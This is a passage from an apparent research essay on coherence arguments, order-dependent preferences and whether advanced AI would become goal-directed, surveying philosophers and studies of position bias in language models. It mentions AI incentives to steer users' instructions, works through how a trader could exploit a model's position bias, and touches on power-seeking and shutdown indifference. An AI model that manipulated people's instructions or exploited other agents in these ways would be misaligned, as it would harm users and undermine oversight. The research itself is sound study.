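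Inferring goals from behaviour is no easier. Levine notes that many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world are compatible with the same behaviour. According to a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it can't rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

Still, a circular journey is not always a waste. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted some time in Paris and got it, even though the airline could describe the trip as a successful money pump.

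The example bears on a long-running dispute about what preferences rank. If they rank only the states one ends up in, the money spent on the trip bought nothing, but if they rank whole histories, the trip may have been the best history available. In that case, though, any circle of trades might be something the agent wanted for its own sake, and money pumps appear to prove nothing. People also never choose between two complete histories of the world, so it is unclear how such preferences would guide them.

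A common compromise is to let preferences concern histories but to treat histories as the same if they differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. Money pumps then work again in many cases. Suppose the traveller has cyclic preferences between Paris, Rome and Berlin for the same week in July, and pays to exchange tickets until the original one comes back. Unless the traveller enjoys exchanging tickets, they have paid the fees for nothing. Whether a circle of trades is a loss therefore depends on whether the agent cares about the trades themselves.

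### Differences that justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome wanted to limit redescription without banning it. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would look cowardly. Staying at home is then two different outcomes, and he has an orderly ranking:

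1. Home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative was mountaineering

Broome argues that transitivity forbids nothing if people may always distinguish outcomes in this way. He therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his second version, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between those whose difference could not justify a preference.

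Either version gives a sensible answer in simple cases. Eating ice cream before a meal differs from eating it afterwards because the order affects how much one enjoys the meal. An item's place on a list usually has no such effect, so "B, considered first" and "B, considered last" are either the same outcome or equally good ones. The last-item agent therefore cannot justify its choices by appealing to the order.

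Writing order into the outcomes this way requires someone to decide what it is reasonable to care about, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't define a good reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome considers the view that inconsistent combinations of preferences are irrational but no single preference is. He argues that this view is unstable, because consistency requirements rule nothing out unless some single preferences can also be irrational, such as one between Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

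This is a serious problem for a coherence argument about machines, which is meant to hold whatever the machine's goals are. If the losses count as losses only by human standards of what is worth wanting, a very capable system might not share those standards, because it could be excellent at getting what it wants and still want certain things to come last.

Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory applies only after someone has described the problem, on the assumption that the description includes everything the agent cares about. A separate theory would cover how to choose the description. This keeps decision theory formal, but it also means that we cannot use it to judge whether the last-item agent is rational until we have settled what that agent cares about.

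The philosopher James Dreier proposed looking at the agent's actual preferences. We could ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, but saying yes would support his explanation of his choices. Mamou objects that someone could make the same three choices for another reason. Mauricette loves the mountains and gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that changes with its alternative, so she may well say no, even though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's.

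Baccelli and Mongin also think actual preferences are the best guide of those on offer, though hard to establish. They add a stricter demand, that anyone who names a reason should write it out as a rule and check that the rule produces the choices. They try this on another version of the million-dollar choices that violate independence:

| Prizes in millions | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
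|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

When the prize depends on which of 100 balls is drawn, many people again take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. One standard rule for avoiding regret doesn't explain this pattern. The rule compares the two options ball by ball, and the comparisons come out the same in both choices, so someone following it would take the safe option both times or the risky one both times. The usual redescription makes regret look like the explanation by relabelling winning nothing in the first choice as "zero with regret", on the grounds that it hurts more after turning down a certain prize.

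The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic to rich descriptions of outcomes. He would keep the expected utility rule and limit the utility function instead. He grants that this may be inconvenient for regret, whereas Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider it quite impractical.

### Grace's answer to Shah

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that this makes every agent coherent. On Grace's account, coherence depends on how an agent's behaviour fits with the preferences and beliefs it actually has. The twitching robot is coherent if it wants exactly those twitches, but not if it wants something else and twitches because its preferences conflict, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits the twitches.

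Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week and can't attend the morning classes. Perhaps the assistant wanted that exact sequence, or likes accepting offers. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is incoherent.

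Two parked cars illustrate the same point. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will compromise. An observer sees two stationary cars, but should expect only the second to move once the couple inside settle their argument.

By the same reasoning, an agent that seems incoherent may be coherent. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are strange, but they don't conflict with each other. The same would be true of an agent that really valued an item more because it came last.

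In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Grace also accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses a connection between coherence and goals. Coherence, on this view, can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible, and so could exert pressure on a system. The argument is weakest where it relies on preferences that exist apart from behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what these would be inside a machine, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to act.

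### Would the agent pay for another order?

Grace's reply requires some way of telling whether an agent values an order or merely reacts to it. The following test is a proposal made here, not an established method. It has two parts:

- Payment: would the agent pay to have the options come in a different order, if it would receive the same things either way?
- Reflection: after seeing the options in both orders, does it stand by its choices?

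Suppose a kitchen is about to serve dessert first, and a diner would pay 3 dollars to have the same two dishes in the opposite order. The diner has tried both orders and still wants dessert last. Eating dessert last is therefore a different outcome from eating it first, and the diner's preferences need no further justification. The diner would pay nothing to have the menu list dessert last, so only the order of eating belongs in the outcome.

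Suppose the last-item agent will receive B whatever happens. If "B, considered last" is worth 2 dollars more to it than "B, considered first", it should pay up to 2 dollars to see A first and B second. If it won't pay anything, the four-outcome table is wrong about what it wants. For the reflection part, the agent sees both orders and then says whether it still thinks B was worth an extra dollar. If it says that A and B are equally good and that it would rather have kept the dollar, the bonus was a quirk in how it compares things.

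An agent might pay for a particular order only because of what it would receive as a result, so when we ask whether it would pay for the order itself, we have to hold fixed what it receives. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, but the agent values B at 11 when B comes last, and so takes it. An agent that knew about this quirk might pay to have A come last, to make sure it ended up with A. Similarly, MacIver's agent would pay to hear the easy offer about the logical formulae first, because checking it leads to a profit.

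A harder problem is that the test's questions also come in some order. If "pay a dollar to see B last" is the last thing the agent hears, the agent may give the bonus to that offer. The tester should ask the question in both orders and count only answers that agree. Reflection has the same weakness, because an agent that sees A, B, B, A has seen A last. If its considered verdict always depends on what it saw most recently, it has no settled verdict. The parcel agent could turn out like this, favouring whichever of speed and safety it reviewed last.

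The two parts of the test can also give conflicting results. An agent might stand by both of its choices but refuse to pay for either order. It may have a gap in its preferences that order happens to fill, as Thornley's agents do, in which case the outcomes don't need to be redescribed. If an agent pays for an order but regrets what it chooses in that order, the test doesn't settle whether order belongs in the outcomes.

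The test is more tolerant than Broome's standard. A machine that reliably paid to have items come last, and never regretted it, would pass, however pointless its taste might seem to people. That seems right if the aim is to predict the machine rather than judge it. The test also makes some of the impossible comparisons possible, because an agent can choose between two lists even though "B, considered first" and "B, considered last" can't both appear on one list. Savage's bets remain impossible to offer.

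Writing order into the outcomes therefore has consequences that an observer can check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related case, a system whose reward R depends on both the state of the world s and the context c, such as the instruction a user has given it. If it maximizes the total over time,

$$U = \sum_{t} R(s_t, c_t),$$

it has an incentive to bring about contexts that pay well, for instance by persuading people to give it easier instructions. A system that valued one order of questions over another would likewise have a reason to influence what people asked it first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest avoiding such incentives by giving a system no preference between different sequences of contexts, and a system built like that should fail the payment part.

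### What follows about goals

The last step of the coherence argument is from expected utility to goal-directed behaviour, and how much it establishes depends on what counts as an outcome.

If outcomes include only what the agent ends up with, the last-item agent does not maximize expected utility, and its payments are real losses. Under this definition, an agent that does maximize expected utility has goals about how things turn out, so it may have reason to gather resources that help with many such goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models final goals as utilities over final outcomes, but expresses doubt that the threat of sure losses would turn optimized agents into expected utility maximizers.

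If outcomes include order for any agent that passes the test, the diner counts as an expected utility maximizer, but the last-item agent still doesn't. The diner is also goal-directed, but one of the diner's goals is a sequence of events. If we predict that a machine like this will pursue the same ends across many situations, we must also predict that it will try to arrange the order of events or questions.

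If outcomes are whole histories and any difference between histories counts, every system maximizes expected utility, including the last-item agent and the twitching robot. The argument's third step, that advanced agents will be representable as expected utility maximizers, is then true even without money pumps, but it doesn't support the fourth step. To get from the third step to the fourth, a coherence argument needs to use the same description of outcomes throughout, and to give reasons for thinking it describes what the system actually cares about.

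## Order-dependent choices in language models

Large language models often choose differently when the same options come in a different order. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In most experiments on its preferences, researchers describe two options, labelled A and B, and ask the model to choose one letter. They either ask many times and count the answers or read the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". Then they swap the options and ask again.

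### Order effects as a sign of indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and pooled the answers. They then fitted utilities that vary at random around an average, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

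$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{with} \quad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}.$$

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ turns d into a probability. The formula fit larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

Pooling the two orders removes order effects from the results. Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that language models use position to express indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. On their reading, GPT-4o has no preference at $3,000 and answers "A" because it has to pick an option, much like the agents in Rubinstein and Salant's theorem that use order only to break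 ties. They add that the fitted utilities predict new choices much better when the data include both orders.

Neither piece of evidence distinguishes indifference from a position bonus. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at 3,000 dollars, it would take the money at 3,100 in either order. If it still answered "A" both times at 3,100, it would have either a bonus for the first option or a gap in its preferences, and three widely spaced sums cannot show which. Pooling the two orders would also improve the predictions if there were a bonus, because the bonus helps each option in one order and so cancels out, leaving a lean towards the better option.

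In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) collected data that better separate the two readings. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. For the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they counted how often the model chose the same position after the portfolios swapped places.

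| Type of choice | Decided by position | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 0% |
| The higher return comes with more risk | 14% | 4–20% |
| Both have the same estimated utility | 42% | 27–59% |

If position only broke ties, it would decide nearly all the choices in the last row and very few in the middle one. The share in the last row is lower partly because the portfolios were not tied, since the models favoured one of the two by average odds of about six to one after correcting for position. Some choices in the middle row may also have been close to ties. But position mattered more as the difference in utility shrank, as it would with a bonus of limited size.

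Buchanan and Foster also estimated the size of the bonus. For Qwen 3 (14B), a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, coming first was worth about 2.2 percentage points of expected return. An agent that gives up return to get the option in a particular position is not breaking a tie. The data fit equally well with the agent having a gap in its preferences, about 2.2 points wide on either side, within which it chooses by position. They write in their main text that position bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence, but the 14% in their appendix contradicts this.

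### What a trader could do with the bonus

Buchanan and Foster did not trade with the models, but one can work out from their estimates how a trader might exploit Qwen 3 (14B). Its utility for a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is roughly

$$V = \mu - 0.0033\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

and the portfolio listed first gets a bonus of 2.2. Suppose the model holds a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, for which V is 6.7. The trader makes two offers, each time listing the new portfolio first.

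| Offer | Return | Standard deviation | V | V with bonus | V of portfolio held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 40% | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Second | 8% | 35% | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The model's most probable answer is to switch both times. It ends up with a lower return and more risk than it started with, so it has followed a dominated strategy. It would not have made the same exchange in one step, because 5.9 is less than 6.7. Its perfect record in choices where one portfolio is better in both respects doesn't prevent the two-step loss, because each swap involves a trade-off.

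This is a prediction from a fitted formula, and a real trader could find the model harder to exploit. In the experiment, the model chose between two new portfolios, and it may respond differently to an offer to swap. The bonus also varies with the portfolios on offer. For the smaller Qwen 3 (8B), the bonus switched from favouring the first position to the second when Buchanan and Foster drew a different sample of choices. If the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, it makes each swap only about 60% of the time.

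A trader could also influence the model's choice by adding an option. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. For Gemma 4 (31B), a Google model, the average score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. The models most sensitive to position also tended to be the most sensitive to the third option.

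### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that models' choices often don't fit a single ranking even after correcting for order, so a position bonus is often not the only source of inconsistency. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks: choosing which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

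Their test uses a property of any single ranking with random noise added to it. If a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then

$$p(a, c) \ \ge\ \max\{p(a, b),\ p(b, c)\},$$

where p(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. A model that picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c only 60% of the time breaks this rule, even though it has no cycle. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall and compared it with simulations in which choices depended only on the items' overall win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. Some triples were full cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

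To rule out order as the cause, the researchers repeated the test within each wording and each order, and the shortfall persisted. But they had numbered the items, and within one "order" the lower-numbered item of a pair always takes the same position. A constant bonus for the second position could therefore still produce a cycle, as it did for the agent that always considers items in alphabetical order.

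The pooled data are better evidence that order is not the whole cause, because pooling cancels a constant bonus and the shortfall remained. A bonus that differs from pair to pair could explain part of the shortfall, because it would pull some pooled results closer to 50% than others. Such a bonus could not explain a full cycle, because the better option would still win more than half of the pooled choices.

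The labels might also have contributed. In Chawla and colleagues' published procedure, each pair of items gets two random letters as labels, and these seem to stay with the items when the order changes. A model that leans towards certain letters would then favour the same item in both orders, which could create cycles.

Their own explanation is that a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Three rankings are enough for a cycle. If a model uses the rankings abc, bca and cab equally often, it picks a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each. In the mixture they fitted, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

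$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right],$$

where π is how often the model uses ranking k, θ is an item's score in that ranking, and α is the share of answers that are coin tosses.

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. This is the best evidence for several rankings, because random letters cannot explain success on pairs left out of the fit. The number of rankings varied widely. The fit for Gemma 4 (31B) needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes, while the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas.

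Different rankings need not reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

The parcel agent also has more than one ranking, but the order of the questions determines which one it uses, whereas in the mixture the choice is random. Chawla and colleagues suggest building prompt order into a later version, but they did not test whether order makes some rankings more likely than others. Their results therefore don't show whether language models are order-dependent in the way the parcel agent is.

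### Moral rankings that change with order

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models, including the newer GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations went against different principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders made 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total.

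One ranking of the principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets, in the weak sense that the model gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50% in every pair. The probability was always at least 90% in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted just 13 sets.

A mixture of rankings can fit less often than a single ranking because it limits the exact probabilities. If 90% of the rankings in a mixture put a above b, and 90% put b above c, then at least 80% must put a above c. A model that picks a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 60% of the time, therefore fits no mixture, though it fits the single ranking abc in the weak sense. It would also fail the test Chawla and colleagues used for a single ranking with noise. The two sets of results are compatible, since several rankings can predict choices better than one does without describing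 them exactly.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed which choices broke transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none. The 26 include small changes, because swapping two neighbours is enough to change a ranking of seven principles. Some changes were much larger. At one level of severity, reversing the order moved a principle from first place to sixth in the ranking from xAI's Grok.

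Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a single ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The pooled utilities of Mazeika and colleagues could likewise describe a ranking that a model follows in neither order. The comparison is not exact, because Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity as well as order.

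### The QQ equality in a small model

Kang tested whether a language model's answers satisfy the QQ equality, the quantum model's prediction that the chance of answering two questions differently does not depend on which comes first. Kang used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old opinion surveys. For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then entered each possible answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question.

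The answers violated the equality for 13 pairs and satisfied it for 5. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave most of its answers a probability above 99%. If a model always says yes to both questions in one order and no to both in the other, the chance of two different answers is zero in each order. The equality then holds, but it would also hold for a list of stored answers. If the model instead always says yes to both in one order and gives one yes and one no in the other, the equality fails by 100 percentage points because of a single changed answer.

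The violations conflict with the projection rule, but they don't show what produced the answers. For 13 of the pairs, Kang also swapped the letters that stood for the two answers, which changed the verdict for four. Even when told to answer as a survey respondent, the model remained almost certain on seven of the eight pairs tested that way.

The polls that support the equality combine answers from hundreds of people who disagree with one another, whereas one model with one prompt is more like a single respondent. Kang suggests that a mix of personas or models might give a spread of answers closer to a human population's. Even then, the equality could hold for the mix while each model violated the equality in a different direction.

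### Larger models, longer reasoning and training

Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models get larger, but this pattern is less consistent in the portfolio experiments. Position decided only 4% of trade-offs for Gemma 4 (31B), the lowest share of any model. But it decided 15% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 14% for the version with 8 billion. When the portfolios had equal estimated utility, the shares were 59% for the larger version and 38% for the smaller one. Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always chose the same position when the two portfolios were identical, which is harmless because the outcome is the same either way. After a correction for position, its choices between different portfolios contained no cycles. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, so they can't show whether the problem has since gone away.

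Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, but this did not reliably reduce the position effects. The table gives each position effect in percentage points of expected return, calculated by dividing it by the estimated effect of one extra point of return. A minus sign means that the effect favored the second portfolio.

| Model | Bonus without reasoning | Bonus with reasoning |
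|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bonus grew in all four models and changed direction in one. A model that has written several sentences in favour of the first portfolio may be less likely to choose the second, though the experiment did not test this explanation. A short explanation on request also differs from the long reasoning that developers now train models to do. Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested do reason at length, and their choices still broke the rule for a single ranking. Two of these models had the smallest (GPT-OSS 20B) and largest (OLMo 3 7B) excess shortfall of the seven on the car dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models without reasoning. A better test would vary only the length of reasoning in one strong model.

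Training against order effects worked well in one narrow setting. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose portfolios according to a utility function they specified. They also penalized it for favouring one of two identical portfolios and for changing its preference when two portfolios swapped places. On new portfolio choices, a nearly risk-neutral version showed no measurable position bias and no cycles. An earlier version, trained without those penalties, chose the first option 57% of the time. The tests covered only portfolios, so they don't show whether the training would also make the model's moral judgments or its preferences among jokes more consistent.

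### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that systems that predict the next word must have exploitable preferences, because choosing the most probable description of an action differs from choosing the most valuable action. If he is right, better training could never make such a system fully coherent.

When the options have short labels, the argument proves too much. A language model gives each label i a score uᵢ and chooses it with probability

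$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as choosing the option with the highest utility after adding a certain kind of random noise to each score. Nothing in the formula prevents training from making every score equal to the option's utility, whatever order the options come in. At a temperature close to zero, the model would then always choose the best option, and no money pump would work against it. The Llama model with almost no aversion to risk came close to this for portfolios, though it remained a next-word predictor.

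Goldstein's point is stronger when a model has to describe its action in its own words. Suppose a model gives a good action a total probability of 60%, split evenly among ten sentences, and a bad action 40%, all on one sentence. The most probable sentence describes the bad action, because each sentence describing the good action has a probability of only 6%. A model that added up the probabilities for each action before choosing would avoid this mistake.

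Randomness can also make a model exploitable even if its scores are perfect. At a temperature of 1, a model whose scores equal its utilities accepts a swap that lowers its utility by x units with probability 1/(1 + eˣ). Its average loss per offer is x/(1 + eˣ), which is greatest when x is about 1.28. For the trained Llama model, one unit of utility is about one percentage point of return, so it would accept a swap that lowered its return by 1.28 points about 22% of the time. It would lose about 0.28 points per offer on average, and a trader could keep making offers. Lowering the temperature would stop this loss, so the loss doesn't follow from next-word prediction itself.

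### Preferences without incentives

The models give up nothing by choosing in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the same preferences would guide what they do elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

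They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. A panel of other language models compared the two texts without being told which version had produced each.

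The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models could have written better, because texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against texts written from the same prompt without it, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The sponsor also affected their writing, since texts written when the prize was money for something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor.

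A model might have a preference and still see no reason to write better because of it, perhaps because it does not believe in the sponsor or already treats every task as worth doing well. The experiment also did not ask the models to choose between actions with different outcomes, as a trader would. But the coherence argument requires preferences that guide what a system does, and a utility function that predicts 94% of a model's stated choices is not enough to establish that the model has such preferences. The same doubt applies to order effects. A position bonus in a questionnaire leaves a model worse off only if the bonus also affects its decisions when it trades, books or buys.

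## Whether advanced AI would be pushed to lose its order-dependence

The second premise of the coherence argument is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. For that to hold, something has to change an agent in response to its losses. Grace names three candidates: the agent itself, the people or selection processes that produce it, and competition from agents that waste less. On this view, coherence is a force that gives agents an incentive to change and makes some changes more likely, but does not guarantee them.

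Nobody knows how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making the million-dollar choices that violate independence, even though this inconsistency is well known. Grace warns that this may be a poor guide to machines. Well-designed computers have done things that took humans vastly longer, and how hard it is to remove an inconsistency depends on the mechanisms available for doing so.

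Some of the parcel agent's order effects also seem to cause it no loss. If its booking form includes a question about speed and no trader is around, the agent books the fast road, which is the top option in one of its two rankings. A force that acts on losses would not change this behavior.

### Exploiters

To profit from an agent's order-dependence, an exploiter needs some control over the order of the agent's questions and many chances to trade. Critics of the second premise argue that protection from money pumps is less useful than it seems, because most ways of taking advantage of someone don't depend on inconsistent preferences. A fraudster who lies about the state of the roads can cheat an expected utility maximizer just as easily. An agent with limited time to improve itself might do better to learn to spot lies than to remove its order-dependence.

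Something always controls the order of the options, whether a person or, often, just another piece of software. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models, which read a question and a list of options and give each option a probability in a single pass. Larger systems use such models to route documents or choose an AI agent's next action. Other components of these systems set the order of the options, which can vary between calls.

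Liu and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy across several orders of the options with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. On hard knowledge questions, the share was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than the average. That gap is roughly how much an adversary who knew how the model would respond could lower its accuracy by choosing the order. Software that shuffles the options at random leaves the model's accuracy at its average.

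The gap also grew with the number of options. For OpenAI's Decisions API, it rose from 2.2% with 4 options to 55.8% with 151. It also built up over a series of decisions. On web tasks, the most robust model kept only 53.8% of its average success rate by the fifth step. Exploiters would therefore gain most from systems that choose from long lists and take many steps.

Exploiters may become more common, since a shop that sells to software agents controls the order of its listings and can easily test many arrangements. But exploiters only give an agent a reason to stop losing money to them. The agent could do that by setting a spending limit or refusing to reconsider a booking, and stay order-dependent everywhere else. Exploiters also give it no reason to remove an order effect that nobody can profit from.

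### Training for results and training for consistency

Developers who select a system for good results may not notice its order effects. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied language models that score several documents in one prompt, with a cutoff on the score deciding which documents to keep. Five trained models ranked documents almost equally well. But when the researchers shuffled the documents, the sets that passed the cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer comparing these models on ranking quality would have had little reason to pick the most stable one. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) similarly reports that making a model's recommendations more relevant does not necessarily make its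 pairwise preferences more stable.

Training that rewards results can correct an order effect only if the effect changes the reward. Even an effect that lowers the reward can survive training. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 890,000 examples, with the correct options spread evenly over the positions, and it was still sensitive to order. Reshuffling the options on every pass through the data made little difference.

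Training that directly penalizes order-dependence can reduce order effects even when they do the AI no harm. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on examples where a language model had changed its answer when the options were reordered. Frohmann and colleagues penalized a model for giving the same document different scores in different orders, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When another program answered questions from the top-scoring documents, reordering them changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% with three other training methods that also took order into account.

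Long reasoning may have a similar effect without a special penalty. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, are almost immune. However, Buchanan and Foster found that some small models became more biased when they explained their choices between portfolios. If a question has a right answer, a model that reasons at length can reach it whatever order the options come in, but a choice between a fast road and a safe one may not have a right answer.

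Training on human choices can also give a system definite preferences that those people didn't have. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers, without letting them call the two incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and so look irrational to a system that learns from the choices. A model that learns a single score for each answer will treat the two as comparable even if the person did not.

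Developers might prefer to keep such gaps. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they won't use resources to influence which happens. Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI must be able to handle incomplete preferences. Developers who accept these arguments have a reason to resist some of the pressure towards a complete ranking.

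### Self-modification

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove its own order-dependence. Grace expects this only if the agent can notice the conflict in its preferences, cares about it and has the means to fix it. Grace also finds it unclear whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

The parcel agent's decision about whether to remove its order-dependence is itself order-dependent. After thinking about speed, the agent values the fast road at 3 dollars more than the slow one, and after thinking about safety, at 1 dollar less. Suppose it has just thought about speed and considers making that ranking permanent. The change looks good to it now. But if it thinks about safety before going ahead, it will see that the new version would pay up to 3 dollars to swap the slow road for one worth a dollar less, a loss of up to 4 dollars. By the safety ranking,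 it is better to keep changing its mind than to favour speed forever.

Critics of the second premise count this among the general drawbacks of becoming an expected utility maximizer, since a consistent successor may spend resources on things its inconsistent predecessor did not want. Consistency also takes effort that could go into better maps, and working out a consistent value for every option can require too much computation. The agent might therefore prefer a fix that takes less effort, such as refusing to change roads twice in one day. These critics still expect an agent to become somewhat more consistent, mainly in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

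### Settling preferences in advance

Another possible source of pressure requires neither a trader nor a penalty. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can gain by filling them before any offers arrive. They model such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

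| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

A contract can help them both. Suppose that on 12 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on 24 other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John agrees not to veto the switch to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto the switch to pepperoni on half of those 24 evenings, chosen by a coin toss. On average, they gain as many evenings of anchovy as they lose, and 12 evenings of mushroom become 12 evenings of pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

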